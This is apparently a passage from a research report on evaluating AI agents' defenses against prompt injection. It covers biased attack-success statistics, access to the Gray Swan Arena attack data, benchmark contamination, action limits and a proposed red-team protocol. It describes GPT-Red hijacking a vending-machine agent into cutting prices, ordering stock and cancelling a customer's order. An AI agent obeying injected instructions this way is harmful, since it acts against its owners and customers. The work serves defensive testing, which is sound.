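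Differences between scenarios cause another error. A defense might fail 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, which averages 0.5%. If testers spread 300 attempts evenly over 30 scenarios, three of which are breakable, they will see at least one attack succeed about 79% of the time. If they make all 300 attempts in one scenario chosen at random, they will see no successful attacks about 90% of the time, and the formula would still give a rate below 1%.

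Published confidence intervals often ignore the dependence between related attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% against tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval treats each chat as independent, although a few dozen players made most of them. The rate for a different group of players could easily fall outside it. *CT0* uses a wider kind of interval that allows for related attacks. Its model took the target action in 14 of 89 attacks and the general-purpose model did so in 7, but the interval for the difference runs from zero to 16.9 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

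Counting scenarios instead of attempts avoids much of the problem. If a group of attackers makes 500 attempts in each of 30 scenarios and breaks none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that similar attackers would break fewer than about 10% of similar scenarios, however much the attackers learned along the way. This requires enough scenarios, and they must be a fair sample of the agent's work. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, has three categories with only two to four cases each, so one different outcome changes a category's success rate by 25 to 50 percentage points. No successes in three cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to 63%.

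### Who should have the attacks

An open log lets outsiders check a developer's claims. For example, the test in *CT0* was possible because Gray Swan had published some attacks. It showed that the specialized model was, if anything, easier to hijack. But attackers can reuse open attacks, and developers can train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. A private log avoids both problems, but outsiders must trust the people who run the test.

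Gray Swan divided access to the Arena's data three ways.

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios and judging software, plus 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that did not work on any closed model |
| Participating laboratories | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK and US government institutes | The full competition data |

Researchers can also ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model. The 95 public attacks are a poor substitute because they are among the weakest successful attacks in the log.

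*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that laboratories receive a share of the attacks to train defenses, while the attacks they don't receive keep the benchmark usable for later tests. However, every participating laboratory can train on 493 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks (18%), which target the open-weight models Qwen3 VL and SecAlign 70B, as well as the attacks on its own models. The remaining attacks may include near-copies of the ones it trains on, since players used the same templates on several models.

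OpenAI took part in the competition, so it could receive the attacks on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues describe the human attacks in their test of GPT-5.6 as held out. Nothing suggests otherwise, but outsiders can't check. The government institutes could check because they have the full data. CAISI plans to use the data to advise on the design of later competitions and to improve its own security measurements, but it has not announced plans to audit companies' claims.

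A developer with a private test set can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before training begins. An auditor who later sees the set can then confirm that nobody changed it. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer kept the attacks out of training, so someone else should hold the set if possible.

Repeated competitions deal with aging attacks more directly. Gray Swan planned to run the Arena every quarter and has since run it more often. CAISI argues for repeating such tests because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular targets and defenses. Each new edition gives every model in it a fresh test, including models trained on the previous edition's attacks.

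Attack success rates from different editions of a competition are hard to compare. If the rate falls from 3% to 1%, the models may be better, the scenarios may be harder to attack, or the best players may have stayed away. Organizers could include one or two old models in every edition, under hidden names. If an old model's rate also fell by two thirds, the newer models' lower rates would be weak evidence of progress. Reusing a few unpublished scenarios would also help, although returning players would remember them.

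### Whether training the model can be enough

The results from the Arena and from the twelve published defenses support Dziemian and colleagues' call for limits on what an injection can do. A limit enforced by the surrounding software doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. For example, if the software requires the user's approval before the agent pays a new recipient, an email can't bypass that requirement, however it is worded.

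Testing can't show that a model is safe enough for actions where a single successful attack would be a disaster. Even 29,000 failed attacks are consistent with a success rate of one in 10,000, and the next attacker may try something that none of the testers did. The failures of current models are a weaker argument for caution, because they don't prove that every model would fail, and attack success rates have fallen a lot.

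The acceptable attack success rate depends on what the agent can do. Dziemian argues that 0.5% is a serious risk because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of those inputs are not attacks, so the risk to one user is lower than that volume suggests. If an agent reads one malicious message a day and each has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker will hijack it about once every 200 days. Across 10,000 such agents, that is 50 hijackings a day. Users might accept this if the worst result is a bad summary, but not if the agent can empty a bank account.

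Limits on agents can reduce their performance and still leave some attacks possible. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a design that protects groups of agents when they pass work to one another. No attack succeeded in one benchmark, but in another the agents' average task success was 3.2 points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. A simple permission rule would also do little in many of the Arena's scenarios. For example, an email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, so a rule that allows this would also let an injection hide an urgent notice.

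A limit can also be too loose. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The system enforced its minimum price of 50 cents, but the minimum should have been a share of what each item cost.

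Developers therefore need both limits on an agent's actions and training against attacks. Limits should cover actions that are rare in normal use and cause serious harm when they go wrong, such as payments and deletions. Training has to address the harm an agent can do with the permissions it needs for routine work.

### A test protocol

The steps below follow from these results, though nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

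1. Fix the defense, its thresholds and the agent's settings. Write down what counts as an attempt and as a success. Measure how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes, and repeat this during every later step with attacks present.
2. Replay held-out attacks from the log against the defended and undefended agents. Hold out whole templates, players and scenarios, and include neutral text in the same places.
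3. Replay attacks from another game, after removing those with near-copies in the training data.
4. Run an automated attacker that the developer did not use in training, with up to 500 attempts in each of at least 30 new scenarios. Record how many attempts it needs for its first success with and without the defense.
5. Give people who did not contribute to the log the same scenarios and a description of the defense. Pay them for their time, with a prize for the first break in each scenario.
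6. Repeat the last two steps with the system's limits and filters switched on. The Arena's organizers asked companies to switch off their filters, and the GPT-5.6 tests also left out such protections, so those results describe the model rather than the product.

The human test is affordable if it stays small. The Arena paid about 15 cents in prizes per chat, so prizes for 15,000 attempts would cost about $2,200. That is far too little to attract 20 skilled people for a week, and their wages will be the main expense.

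Each result supports only narrow claims. If the developer uses any of the new attacks to improve the defense, those attacks become training data, and the improved version needs to be tested in new scenarios with new attackers.

| Result | What the developer can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Few held-out attacks work | The defense stops attacks like those in the log | Whether it stops other methods |
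| Few attacks from another game work | It doesn't depend only on one game's rules and players | Whether small changes would revive the attacks |
| An automated attacker breaks few scenarios | It resists this attacker, with this many attempts | Whether people or other programs would do better |
| New human attackers break few scenarios | It resists people with similar skill, time and information | Whether it resists better-funded attackers or later methods |
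| Attackers hijack the agent but can't cause serious harm | The limits held in these scenarios | Whether they cover tools and tasks added later |
| Ordinary task completion stays the same | The defense costs little on tasks like these | Whether it disrupts other kinds of work |
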